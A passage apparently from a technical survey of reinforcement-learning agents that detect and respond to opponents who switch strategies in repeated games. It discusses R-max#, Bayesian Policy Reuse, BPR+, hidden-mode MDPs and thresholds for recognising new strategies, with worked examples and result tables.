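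Adding ε-greedy exploration to MDP-CL raised its average reward from 1.726 to between 1.75 and 1.80 for values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ the average fell to 1.385, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 89% to 68%. The gain was probably small because one random move reveals little in this game. To discover the lower price, the buyer has to make an offer that the seller rejects and then a suitable offer in the third round.

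### R-max and R-max#

R-max explores by being optimistic about state-action pairs it has tried fewer than $m$ times. Its model assumes that each of these pairs leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, forever. The agent follows the optimal policy for this model, which leads it either towards these pairs or towards rewards it already knows to be good. Because it plans several moves ahead, it will accept a poor reward now to reach a pair it wants to test. After $m$ visits, it replaces the optimistic values with the observed averages and permanently treats the pair as known.

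When a known state-action pair has gone more than $\tau$ rounds without an update, R-max# erases its data on that pair and restores the optimistic values. It then solves the model again and tries to revisit the pair. For example, an agent defecting against Bully will eventually reset the actions available after "defect, cooperate". It has to cooperate to reach that state, and if the opponent has switched to Tit-for-Tat, the next move will reveal the switch.

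As published, R-max# stops updating a state-action pair once the pair is known, so even a pair that the agent visits every round expires $\tau$ rounds after the agent last learned it. The agent therefore keeps relearning the whole model, including the parts it is using successfully. Against Tit-for-Tat, it must relearn all eight state-action pairs, which takes at least 16 rounds with $m = 2$, the value Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma.

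They prove that R-max# eventually recovers from a switch. Let $C$ be the number of rounds R-max needs to try every pair $m$ times with high probability, and set $\tau = 2C$. Let $H$ be the number of rounds the agent plans ahead, $\epsilon$ the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent then achieves an expected return within $2\epsilon$ of the best response to the new strategy, after a number of rounds of order

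$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|\,H^3}{\epsilon^3}\,\log^2\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\delta}.$$

(The published theorem has an extra factor $m$, although the proof has already replaced $m$ with its value in terms of the other quantities.)

The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The agent knows its states, actions and rewards.
2. The policy it computes from the pairs it knows is close to optimal for that part of the game.
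3. The opponent keeps each strategy for at least $4C$ rounds.
4. The agent learns every pair within a bounded time, and does so again after each reset.

The third assumption comes from the timing of the resets. One cycle of resetting and relearning takes $2C$ rounds. If the opponent switches just after the agent has relearned a pair, the agent keeps the outdated estimate until the next cycle, so recovery can take two cycles.

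The fourth assumption fails even in the prisoner's dilemma. Bully never cooperates, so an agent facing it can never visit the two states in which the opponent last cooperated. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong for some games. The bound is also far too large to guide the choice of $\tau$. With four states, two actions, $H = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and all hidden constants equal to 1, the bound is about 800 million rounds, but the experiments lasted at most 1,000. The theorem supports the idea that regular resets eventually expose a switch, but the evidence for using R-max# in games of ordinary length has to come from experiments.

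### How well the resets worked

In the bargaining game with a switch at negotiation 100, the score depended heavily on $\tau$. The omniscient player would average about 3 if the switch came halfway. These are some of the results:

| τ | Average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.101 | 61% |
| 60 | 1.643 | 72% |
| 80 | 2.034 | 77% |
| 100 | 2.164 | 81% |
| 120 | 1.942 | 81% |
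| 140 | 1.746 | 81% |
| 180 | 1.736 | 89% |
| R-max, no resets | 1.786 | 91% |

The agent needed about 25 negotiations to learn a response, so with $\tau = 20$ its first estimates expired before it had finished. With $\tau = 180$ it hardly had time to benefit from relearning. The best result came at $\tau = 100$, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had chosen to match the switching time. R-max# averaged 1.782 over all eleven values they tried, almost exactly the same as R-max. So in this game, an agent that cannot estimate when switches occur has no clear reason to expect the resets to help.

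Random switching in the prisoner's dilemma is a harder test because no single $\tau$ can match every switch. The table shows the average reward per round at three switching probabilities, with each algorithm at its best settings:

| Agent | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient player | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max# CL | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| MDP-CL with softmax exploration | 1.94 | 1.99 | 2.05 |
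| MDP-CL | 1.70 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| R-max# | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

Softmax exploration raised MDP-CL's score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is strong evidence that drift exploration helps when combined with a detector. R-max# alone did slightly worse than MDP-CL without drift exploration. The best $\tau$ for R-max# was 55, but strategies lasted only 50 to 100 rounds on average, so it often relearned a strategy shortly before the opponent dropped it. It also couldn't react early to an obvious switch.

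R-max# CL adds that ability by running R-max# alongside MDP-CL's periodic comparison of models. It resets the whole model when the comparison raises an alarm. Because the comparison can detect visible switches, R-max#'s own resets are needed mainly for shadowed ones and can be less frequent. The best $\tau$ for R-max# CL in this experiment was 90.

The advantage was smaller in bargaining. When the seller switched at random times among four pricing strategies, R-max# CL averaged 1.95 and R-max# 1.91, not a statistically significant difference. R-max averaged 1.67 and the omniscient player 2.70. The two exploring agents earned more than R-max even though they closed deals in only about 70% to 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for R-max.

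Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also tested nine opponents that chose at random between two strategies in each round and switched halfway through 500 rounds. At its best setting, $\tau = 250$, R-max# averaged 1.96 points a round, the same as R-max. It scored about 0.09 more than R-max against the six opponents that included Bully, but about 0.21 less against the three that mixed Tit-for-Tat with Pavlov, where the best response did not change. With $\tau = 100$, its overall average fell to 1.79. Resets therefore raise the average score only if switches often change the best response.

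### Exploring only on suspicion

An agent could save probes by exploring only when it has some reason to suspect a switch. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule with two thresholds for an agent that knows the transition probabilities before and after the change, $T_0$ and $T_1$. If a change occurs with probability $\rho$ in each round, the agent updates its suspicion after every move by

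$$S_n = \frac{1+S_{n-1}}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{T_1(s_{n-1},a_{n-1},s_n)}{T_0(s_{n-1},a_{n-1},s_n)}, \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The product $\rho S_n$ is the odds that the change has already happened. While $S_n$ is at or below a lower threshold $B$, the agent plays its best policy for the old model. Between $B$ and an upper threshold $A$, it explores by choosing the action whose outcome best distinguishes the two models. It stops exploring if the evidence brings $S_n$ back to $B$ or below. Above $A$, it adopts the best policy for the new model.

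Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on a shop that orders stock while customer demand changes from one known distribution to another. With room for 20 items and a penalty of 200 for each lost sale, an omniscient manager's discounted cost was 4,229. A single-threshold rule, which never explores, cost 5,678, and the two-threshold rule cost 5,051. Across six settings, adding the second threshold removed between 29% and 43% of the excess over the omniscient manager's cost. Some improvement was expected, because they tuned the thresholds for lowest cost and setting $A = B$ reproduces the single-threshold rule. The size of the improvement is still good evidence that passive detection can be expensive.

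Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, 2023) point out that a shop detects a change in demand fastest by keeping its shelves full. If it sells out, it cannot tell how many more items customers wanted, so the cheapest stock level may hide a rise in demand. They drop the requirement that the agent know the models before and after the change. Their method finds policies with Q-learning and detects changes from the rewards.

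In the switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, the two-threshold rule makes the agent probe at regular intervals. While the agent defects, play provides no evidence and the likelihood ratio stays at 1, but suspicion still rises because the switch has had more time to occur. With $\rho = 0.01$, the probability that it has happened passes 10% after 11 rounds. If the agent then probes and Bully defects in reply, the agent's suspicion drops to zero and the wait begins again. The gap between probes is close to the 10 rounds that the earlier calculation gave for $N = 100$. CUSUM, another common statistic, adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so it would stay at zero here and never prompt a probe.

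The rule for choosing the exploratory action also needs to change in this game, because it compares only immediate outcomes. After mutual defection, both strategies defect next whatever the agent does, so cooperating and defecting look equally uninformative, even though cooperating would reveal the opponent's strategy one round later. The agent therefore has to plan at least two moves ahead, as R-max# does. If the opponent's new strategy is unseen, the agent also has no $T_1$ for it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing the action that best separates the old model from the alternative hardest to distinguish from it, but they tested only the case of two known models.

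### When probing is expensive or provokes the opponent

In a zero-sum game, the opponent gains whatever the agent loses by departing from its best response. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give this as one reason not to explore blindly. In the earlier calculation, if the agent loses $c$ points per probe and $d$ points per round after an unnoticed switch, the best probing rate is $\sqrt{d/(cN)}$ and the loss is $2\sqrt{cdN}$. With $d = 2$ and $N = 100$, raising $c$ from 1 to 10 lowers the best rate from 0.14 to 0.045 and raises the loss from 28 points to 89. Probing is then worthwhile only if the new strategy lasts more than about 45 rounds. So an agent that loses more per probe should usually probe less often, but it should not probe at all if switches are brief. R-max# is also unsuitable where some actions are dangerous, because its resets make the agent try them again.

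A probe may also change the opponent's behaviour. For example, an opponent playing "grim trigger" cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every later round. If the agent tests it with one defection when 100 rounds remain, it earns 4 points in that round and at most 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of at most 103 instead of the 300 it would earn by cooperating throughout. An agent that remembers only the last round would see an ordinary switch and might not realise that its own defection had caused it. The opponents in the R-max# experiments switched at fixed or random times whatever the agent did, so the scores don't include any points lost by provoking a switch.

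## Recognising a strategy met before

When an opponent returns to a strategy in the agent's library, the agent only has to identify the strategy and can skip another learning phase. A few rounds can be enough if the agent already knows the reward each of its policies gets against each stored strategy.

### Bayesian Policy Reuse

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a method, BPR, based on this kind of knowledge. BPR is designed for a single agent that must choose from a fixed library of policies when it faces an unfamiliar task and has time for only a few attempts. BPR+ applies the method to games by treating each opponent strategy as a task.

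The agent first runs every policy $\pi$ against every known strategy $\sigma$ and records the rewards. The resulting distribution $P(r \mid \sigma, \pi)$ is the performance model. During play the agent keeps a belief $\beta(\sigma)$, its probability that the opponent is currently using $\sigma$. After playing $\pi_t$ and earning $r_t$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\beta_t(\sigma) = \frac{P(r_t \mid \sigma, \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma'} P(r_t \mid \sigma', \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\sigma')}.$$

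One reward therefore changes the agent's estimate of every policy in the library, whereas a bandit algorithm such as UCB updates only the estimate for the policy it just played.

The agent then has to choose its next policy. The obvious choice is the one with the highest expected reward under the belief,

$$\bar r = \max_\pi \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\,E[r \mid \sigma, \pi],$$

but an agent that always does this may never try the policy that would show its belief to be wrong. Rosman and colleagues therefore tested several rules that also explore. "Probability of improvement" sets a target $r^+$ above $\bar r$ and picks the policy most likely to earn it:

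$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\,P(r^+ \mid \sigma, \pi).$$

"Expected improvement" needs no target. It picks the policy most likely to earn anything above $\bar r$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the reward:

$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\,\bigl[1 - F(\bar r \mid \sigma, \pi)\bigr].$$

(Work on optimisation usually calls this second rule probability of improvement, and keeps the name expected improvement for a rule that also weighs the size of the gain.)

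The agent's choice of policy depends heavily on its target reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the agent considers Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully equally likely, playing Pavlov has the highest expected reward, about 2.17 points. The agent cooperates or plays Pavlov if the target is 3, but defects if the target is 4, because only defecting against Pavlov earns a reward of 4 in the long-run models. It does so even though defecting averages just 1.5 over the three strategies.

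Rosman and colleagues compared the rules in a simulated wildlife reserve, where a drone had to find poachers at one of 68 locations and had one stored policy for each. Over ten tasks, expected improvement converged fastest, and probability of improvement did not converge within 50 episodes. Three other rules, including one that draws a task at random from the belief and plays the best response to it, took about 15 episodes, whereas trying every policy in turn could take 68.

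### Four updates by hand

Suppose the agent's library holds the three prisoner's dilemma strategies, and long simulations have produced these rewards:

| Agent's policy | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against Pavlov | Against Bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Play Pavlov | 3 | 3 | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 or 4, equally often | 1 |

There are four possible rewards. To allow for mistakes, the agent assigns probability 0.02 to each reward that did not occur and divides the rest among those that did. A reward that always occurred therefore has probability 0.94, and two equally frequent rewards have 0.48 each. The opponent is playing Bully, but the agent starts by treating each strategy as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest expected reward.

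| Round | Policy | Reward | Tit-for-Tat | Pavlov | Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | Play Pavlov | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.923 |
| 2 | Always defect | 1 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.941 |
| 3 | Always defect | 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.950 |
| 4 | Always defect | 1 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.955 |

In round 1 the agent cooperates and earns 0 points. This reward has probability 0.48 under Bully and 0.02 under each of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, so the belief in Bully becomes $0.48/(0.48+0.02+0.02) = 0.923$. Defecting now has the highest expected reward, so the agent defects in round 2 and earns 1 point. This reward has probability 0.94 under Bully and Tit-for-Tat but 0.48 under Pavlov. The belief in Pavlov falls by about half in each later round.

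The belief in Tit-for-Tat stays near 0.04 because of shadowing, since a constant defector earns 1 point a round against either strategy. The agent could have ruled out Tit-for-Tat in round 2, when the opponent defected even though the agent had cooperated in round 1. The performance models don't capture this because they pool rewards from all rounds, which discards their order.

BPR can use more detailed evidence than rewards. Rosman and colleagues simulated a bank's phone service that had to find which of 20 language models suited a caller. Regret was lowest when the agent updated its belief using the full record of states, actions and next states, higher when it used individual rewards, and highest when it used only the total reward of each call. Regret eventually fell to zero with all three. The full record takes more data to model and more memory to store, so total rewards may be the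 practical choice in a large problem.

The beliefs always add up to 1, even if the true strategy is missing from the library, and this can be useful. In another of their examples, a robot golfer that had practised on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards faced one of 179 yards. After one overshoot its belief moved to the 170-yard hole, and it used the best club from the second shot onwards. But the beliefs only rank the known strategies against each other, so the agent needs a separate test to decide that none of them fits.

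### Why the belief needs a floor

If the agent in the worked example had used raw frequencies, with 0 in place of 0.02, the first reward would have reduced its belief in Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by a likelihood, so a belief of zero stays at zero. If the opponent then switched to Pavlov and the defecting agent earned 4 points, the formula would divide zero by zero.

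Giving every reward a small positive likelihood under each strategy keeps the agent from ruling a strategy out completely, but it can still be slow to recognise a switch. Suppose the agent plays Pavlov against Tit-for-Tat and earns 3 points in each of 50 rounds. Each of those rewards is 47 times as likely under Tit-for-Tat as under Bully, so the odds on Bully shrink to roughly 1 in $10^{84}$. If the opponent then switches to Bully, each new reward multiplies those odds by only 24, and the agent needs about 61 rounds to regard the two strategies as equally likely. The delay is longer if the opponent has kept its old strategy for longer.

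Hernandez-Leal and colleagues solved this in BPR+ by keeping every belief above a small positive value. With a floor of 0.01, the belief in Bully rises to 0.20 after one round of Bully and to 0.85 after two, and the agent starts defecting in the third round. A higher floor makes the agent react faster but also makes it more sensitive to mistakes. With a floor of 0.1, one accidental defection by Tit-for-Tat would raise the belief in Bully to 0.73, just enough to make the agent defect.

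Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2024), in *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games*, derive such a floor from the switching process itself. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an opponent using strategy $i$ uses strategy $j$ in the next round. After each application of Bayes' rule, which produces a belief $\hat\beta$, the agent allows for a possible switch:

$$\beta(j) = \sum_i T_{ij}\,\hat\beta(i).$$

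If every $T_{ij}$ is at least $t^*$, no belief can fall below $t^*$, because the $\hat\beta(i)$ add up to 1. So a floor of 0.01 amounts to assuming at least a 1% chance per round that the opponent will switch to any given strategy.

### BPR+ with a complete library

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues first tested BPR+ against opponents that never switched, in 100 games of 20 rounds each. The agent had models of all three strategies (Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully) and a response to each. Against Bully, its belief in the right strategy reached 1 in 3 rounds. Against Pavlov, its belief in the right strategy was the highest of the three after round 4 but never reached 1, because in some games the agent concluded that it was facing Tit-for-Tat. It still reached the best possible reward in under 5 rounds against every strategy.

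BPR+ was compared with a priori MDP-CL, a version of MDP-CL that also starts with a model of every strategy. A priori MDP-CL needed about 15 rounds against Bully and more than 20 against Pavlov. It plays at random until its data match one stored model perfectly, whereas BPR+ identifies the opponent while playing policies it already estimates will do well.

The difference was larger after a switch. When the opponent changed from Tit-for-Tat to Bully halfway through a 100-round game, BPR+ detected it within 3 rounds, and a priori MDP-CL took more than 30 to reach the new best reward. These are the average rewards per round over 100 games for each of the six possible switches:

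| Switch | Omniscient player | BPR+ | A priori MDP-CL | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to Tit-for-Tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Pavlov to Tit-for-Tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.09 |
| Pavlov to Bully | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.81 | 2.08 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

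More than half of BPR+'s total shortfall comes from the shadowed switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. Over the other five switches, it averaged only 0.06 points less than the omniscient player, while a priori MDP-CL averaged 0.26 less. This is strong evidence that BPR+ identifies strategies quickly when its library is complete, but the game had only three strategies, two of which usually call for the same behaviour.

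The advantage was smaller when strategies lasted longer. Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, let the opponent choose a strategy at random every 200 rounds. With all strategies known in advance, BPR+ averaged 2.24 points a round, a priori MDP-CL 2.18 and the omniscient player 2.53. Saving 10 or 20 rounds of identification matters less in a phase of 200. Slow identification can't explain why BPR+ fell 0.29 short of the omniscient player, since even losing 3 points in each of 5 rounds would lower its average over a phase by only 0.075. Most of the loss probably came from drift exploration and from shadowed switches that took a long time to show up.

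### From single rounds to longer games

A single play of a stochastic game can last many moves, so an agent that learns only its total reward at the end may play the wrong policy for the whole game before it can correct its belief. *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) addresses this with Bayes-Pepper, which combines BPR with an existing learning algorithm called Pepper. Crandall developed Pepper in *Just Add Pepper* to extend learning methods from repeated matrix games to repeated stochastic games. Like R-max, Pepper starts by assuming that every state leads to the highest possible reward, which makes it explore.

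Bayes-Pepper first has a training phase in which it knows who the opponent is. It uses Pepper to learn a policy against each opponent, then records the total rewards and the states and actions that each policy produces against each of them. In later play it doesn't know the opponent's identity. After every game it updates a belief $\beta$ from the total reward. Within a game it updates a second belief $\zeta$ from the moves it observes and mixes the two:

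$$\zeta_t = w\,\beta + (1-w)\,\zeta_{t-1}.$$

The weight $w$ starts at 1 and shrinks with each move, so evidence from the current game gradually replaces the belief the agent started with. If $\zeta$ comes to favour a different opponent, the agent can change its policy before the game ends.

Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers tested it on a small grid with two goals. The nearer goal paid 5 points and the farther one 17, each move cost 1, and a collision cost 5. One opponent usually blocked the way to the farther goal, so the agent did best to take the nearer one, for a total of 3. The other opponent ignored the agent, which could then earn 14. A random process changed the opponent every 5 to 10 games. Over 150 games, the averages per game were:

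| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Omniscient player | 8.48 |
| Bayes-Pepper | 5.44 |
| Fixed policy, learned against both opponents | 3.02 |
| Fixed policy, learned against the blocker | 2.38 |
| Pepper, learning during play | 2.33 |
| Fixed policy, learned against the other opponent | 0.46 |

As Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers acknowledge, the comparison with Pepper is uneven because Bayes-Pepper had already trained against both opponents. The best fixed policy is a fairer baseline, and Bayes-Pepper closed about 44% of the gap between that policy and the omniscient player. The averages come from only ten runs, and rewards varied widely. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) treated Bayes-Pepper and BPR+ as functionally equivalent in its own games.

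A related algorithm, OLSI (opponent learning in sequential interactions), needs no training phase. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, give it three hypotheses about the opponent: a friend who maximises the agent's reward, a foe who minimises it, and a third type whose behaviour the agent estimates from observed frequencies. OLSI plays a best response to the whole belief. After each game it also moves the belief back towards the prior $\beta_0$:

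$$\beta_{k+1} = q_n\,\beta_k + (1-q_n)\,\beta_0,$$

where $q_n$ is the probability that the opponent has not changed after $n$ games. This does the same job as a floor, but the effect grows as a switch becomes due. In a similar grid world where the opponent changed every 10 games, OLSI learned for about 100 games and then took the better goal against each opponent. Pepper mostly settled for the safe one. OLSI had a considerable advantage, though, because its model of switching times was centred on 10 games, the true interval.

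### Planning over a hidden mode

BPR explores by a rule of thumb, but an agent could instead calculate how much a better belief would be worth if it had a model of how the opponent switches. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, provides such a model, the hidden-mode MDP. The environment is always in one of a few modes, each with its own MDP, and when the agent faces an opponent, each of the opponent's strategies is a mode. The agent sees the state but not the mode, which changes at random regardless of what the agent does. One of the paper's examples is a lift controller, with modes for morning rush hour, evening rush hour and quiet periods.

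If the opponent moves from mode $m$ to mode $n$ with probability $X_{mn}$, and action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$ in mode $m$ with probability $Y_m(s,a,s')$, the joint transition probability is

$$P\bigl((n,s') \mid (m,s),a\bigr) = X_{mn}\,Y_m(s,a,s').$$

This makes the problem a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the full state and has to plan using its beliefs about it. The hidden-mode model has far fewer parameters to learn. With $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, it has $N^2MK + M^2$, compared with $M^2N^2K$ for the general POMDP. For the three prisoner's dilemma strategies, it has 105 parameters and the general POMDP has 288. Choi and colleagues' learning algorithm could handle several hundred states and a few modes, while the general POMDP version could not finish in reasonable time.

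An agent that plans over its belief needs no separate rule for drift exploration, because its planning already accounts for the value of checking whether the opponent has switched. With 50 rounds left, for example, if the chance of a switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat exceeds about 1%, cooperating once to check is better than never checking.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that computing a plan from these models is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. They also note that the method can't add new strategies during play. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) works on the hidden-mode form directly instead of converting it to a general POMDP.

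Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues make planning manageable by replacing the infinitely many possible beliefs with a finite set. Their algorithm builds a finite-state machine in which each state represents one belief and the opponent's observed actions determine the transitions. It checks that the stored belief always stays within $\lambda$ of the exact one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. The agent can then solve an ordinary MDP, and the value it loses is at most proportional to $\lambda$. For a rock-paper-scissors opponent with four known strategies and $\lambda = 0.25$, 11 beliefs were enough. On recordings of people assembling furniture and surgeons removing cataracts, the method predicted the next action or tool from more than 30 options with up to 40% accuracy.

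The construction provably succeeds if the opponent switches often enough, but the condition is too strict for the opponents that BPR+ faced. With $n$ strategies, the smallest entry of the switching matrix must exceed a threshold of at least $1/(2n)$. For three strategies, the opponent would then leave its current strategy with a probability above one third in every round and keep each one for fewer than three rounds on average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the construction still worked in the rock-paper-scissors example, where the smallest switching probability was at most 0.12, below the required 0.125.

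### When identification is not enough

BPR+ lost nothing when it misidentified Pavlov as Tit-for-Tat during mutual cooperation, so a good response does not always require correct identification. In other cases, correct identification is not enough to produce a good response.

If the agent's belief is 0.4 for Bully and 0.3 each for Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, the response to Bully, the most likely strategy, is to defect. Defecting has an expected reward of $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 \times 2.5 = 1.45$, while playing Pavlov has an expected reward of $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 2.0$. If the other two strategies remain equally likely, defecting is better only when the belief in Bully exceeds 0.71.

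In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to methods that estimate the opponent's type and then play the matching response. The objection is weaker against BPR, whose basic rule already averages over the belief. They use level-K reasoning, in which a level-0 player follows some baseline rule and each higher level plays a best response to the level below.

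Their other objection is that a stored response may be best only from the start of a game. An agent that has been playing a different policy may have reached a position that never came up when the response was trained. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, always cooperating is a good response to Pavlov only until somebody defects, after which confusing Pavlov with Tit-for-Tat becomes harmful.

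Kalanther and colleagues tested both objections in a pursuit game on a 25-by-25 grid, where obstacles often hid the players from one another. Two pursuers, one watching from above and one on the ground, tried to catch an evader before it reached its destination. The evader used one of nine levels for the whole game, and the pursuers had a trained response to each. Some versions of the team used a classifier to estimate the evader's level at every step and played the matching response. Another version used reinforcement learning to choose among the same nine responses based on the reward they led to.

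The reward-trained selector earned 19.8% more than a classifier trained on games between fixed pairs of policies, and 11.2% more than one trained on games in which the classifier's own estimates determined the policies. The selector often did not choose the response that matched the evader's true level, and late in the game it chose that response no more often than random selection would, even though matching responses played from the start of a game won 32% more on average than the alternatives.

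A further test separates the effect of misidentifying the evader's level from the effect of unfamiliar positions. Kalanther and colleagues let a classifier-based team start the game, then revealed the evader's true level and had the team play the matching response. The later they revealed it, the less the team earned, and with a long enough delay it did worse than the reward-trained selector, which was never told the level. Some of that loss must come from the classifier's mistakes before the reveal. But the result, together with the selector's choices, is good evidence that a matching response can be a poor way to continue a game that another policy began.

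These results come from one game, and the evader never switched during play. The selector also needed 40 million training steps against the same nine levels it later faced, and an agent meeting a new strategy during play would not have had that training. For repeated games with few states, choosing a response by its expected reward under the belief is still simpler. In longer games, the agent also needs to know how well each stored response performs from the current position.

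## Deciding that the strategy is a new one

A belief over the strategies in the library can't show that the opponent is using none of them, because its probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the library holds strategies A and B, which the agent considers equally likely, and the next reward has likelihood 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B. Bayes' rule raises the belief in A to $0.02/(0.02+0.001)$, or 95%. The reward was very unlikely under both strategies, but the update depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, so 0.8 and 0.04 would have given the same result. A second reward with the same likelihoods raises the belief in A to 99.8%.

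The belief sometimes doesn't change after a switch. Suppose the library contains only Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and the opponent switches to Bully. Both stored responses then earn 0 or 1 point a round, but both performance models predict 3. If each unexpected reward has the same likelihood of 0.02 under both models, as in the worked example for BPR, the update leaves the belief unchanged.

Other ways of tracking known strategies have the same gap. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that counts how often each model predicts the opponent's action and turns the counts into probabilities. If no model predicted the action, the agent either skips the update or raises every count. Skipping the update leaves no record of the failure. Raising every count makes the probabilities more equal, which looks like ordinary uncertainty between known strategies. Mridul and colleagues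 designed OPS-DeMo for a fixed set of strategies, so after a switch it responds to the most probable one. To discover that a strategy is new, an agent has to measure how well each model fits on its own, not just how it compares with the other models.

### Thresholds on fit and on results

BPR+ does this with a moving average. For each known strategy $\sigma$, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues average the likelihoods of the last $n$ rewards, given the policies $\pi$ that earned them:

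$$\hat p_i(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(r_{i-j}\mid \sigma, \pi_{i-j}).$$

The agent starts a learning phase if the average under every known strategy stays below a threshold $\rho$ for $n$ rounds. The values $\rho = 0.8$ and $n = 7$ were chosen by experiment. In the Bully example, if expected rewards have likelihood 0.94, both averages fall to 0.81 after one round of Bully and 0.68 after two. The agent declares the strategy new after eight rounds, when both averages have been below 0.8 for seven rounds.

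The rule cannot distinguish a poor model from an unpredictable opponent. An agent that plays Pavlov against Bully earns 0 and 1 equally often, so even a correct model gives each reward a likelihood of only about 0.48. The average never reaches 0.8, and the agent would declare Bully new at every encounter. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if the correct model predicts almost every reward.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to simulated rewards, which makes $\rho$ even harder to interpret because the likelihood is then a density. A density can exceed 1, and this one peaks at about $0.4/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With $s = 0.1$, the peak is 4, and any reward within 1.8 standard deviations of the mean has a density above 0.8. With $s = 0.5$ or more, the peak is below 0.8, so the agent would declare a new strategy even if every reward matched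 the mean exactly. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 doesn't change the game, but it divides every density by 10, so $\rho$ has no fixed scale. Dividing each density by its peak would remove the units, but $\rho$ would then have to be below 0.71, the average score when the model is right.

Bayes-ToMoP, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, ignores likelihoods here and looks at results. It is designed for competitive games, and it also reasons about what the opponent expects the agent to do. With $r_k = 1$ for a win and 0 otherwise, its win rate over the last $h$ games is

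$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=i-h+1}^{i} r_k.$$

The agent declares a new strategy when $\theta_i < \delta$. The threshold $\delta$, set to 0.7 in the experiments, has to be lower than the win rate of every stored best response against the strategy it was made for. Otherwise the agent would raise an alarm while playing perfectly well against a difficult known opponent. If $\theta(\pi,\sigma)$ is the win rate of policy $\pi$ against strategy $\sigma$, the condition is

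$$\delta < \min_\sigma \max_\pi \theta(\pi,\sigma).$$

The published formula instead takes the minimum over policies and the maximum over strategies, which can set the limit too high. Suppose the best response to a strong opponent wins 60% of games against that opponent and 80% against a weak one, and the best response to the weak opponent wins 95% against the weak opponent. The published formula allows any $\delta$ up to 0.8, but at 0.7 the agent would keep classifying the strong opponent as new.

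A low win rate also doesn't prove that every stored response fails, because it reflects only the policies the agent played. An agent that is slow to recognise a returning strategy can lose enough games with the wrong response to trigger the alarm.

RL-CD ("reinforcement learning with context detection") predates both algorithms. da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, developed it for single agents in changing environments. It keeps several models of the environment and tracks a quality $E_m$ for each one, based on how well model $m$ predicts. It uses the best of them, and creates a new one when even the best is too poor:

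$$\max_m E_m < E_{\min}.$$

When RL-CD is applied to an opponent, it in effect tests predictions about the MDP that the opponent's strategy induces. It can therefore detect that events occur in an unexpected order even if the rewards look familiar. BPR+ cannot detect this because its pooled reward distributions don't record the order of events.

### Testing a single model

These thresholds don't take account of how good a fit the correct model would normally achieve. An agent can find that out by simulation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turn this idea into a statistical test. The test works on one model at a time, without comparing it with alternatives:

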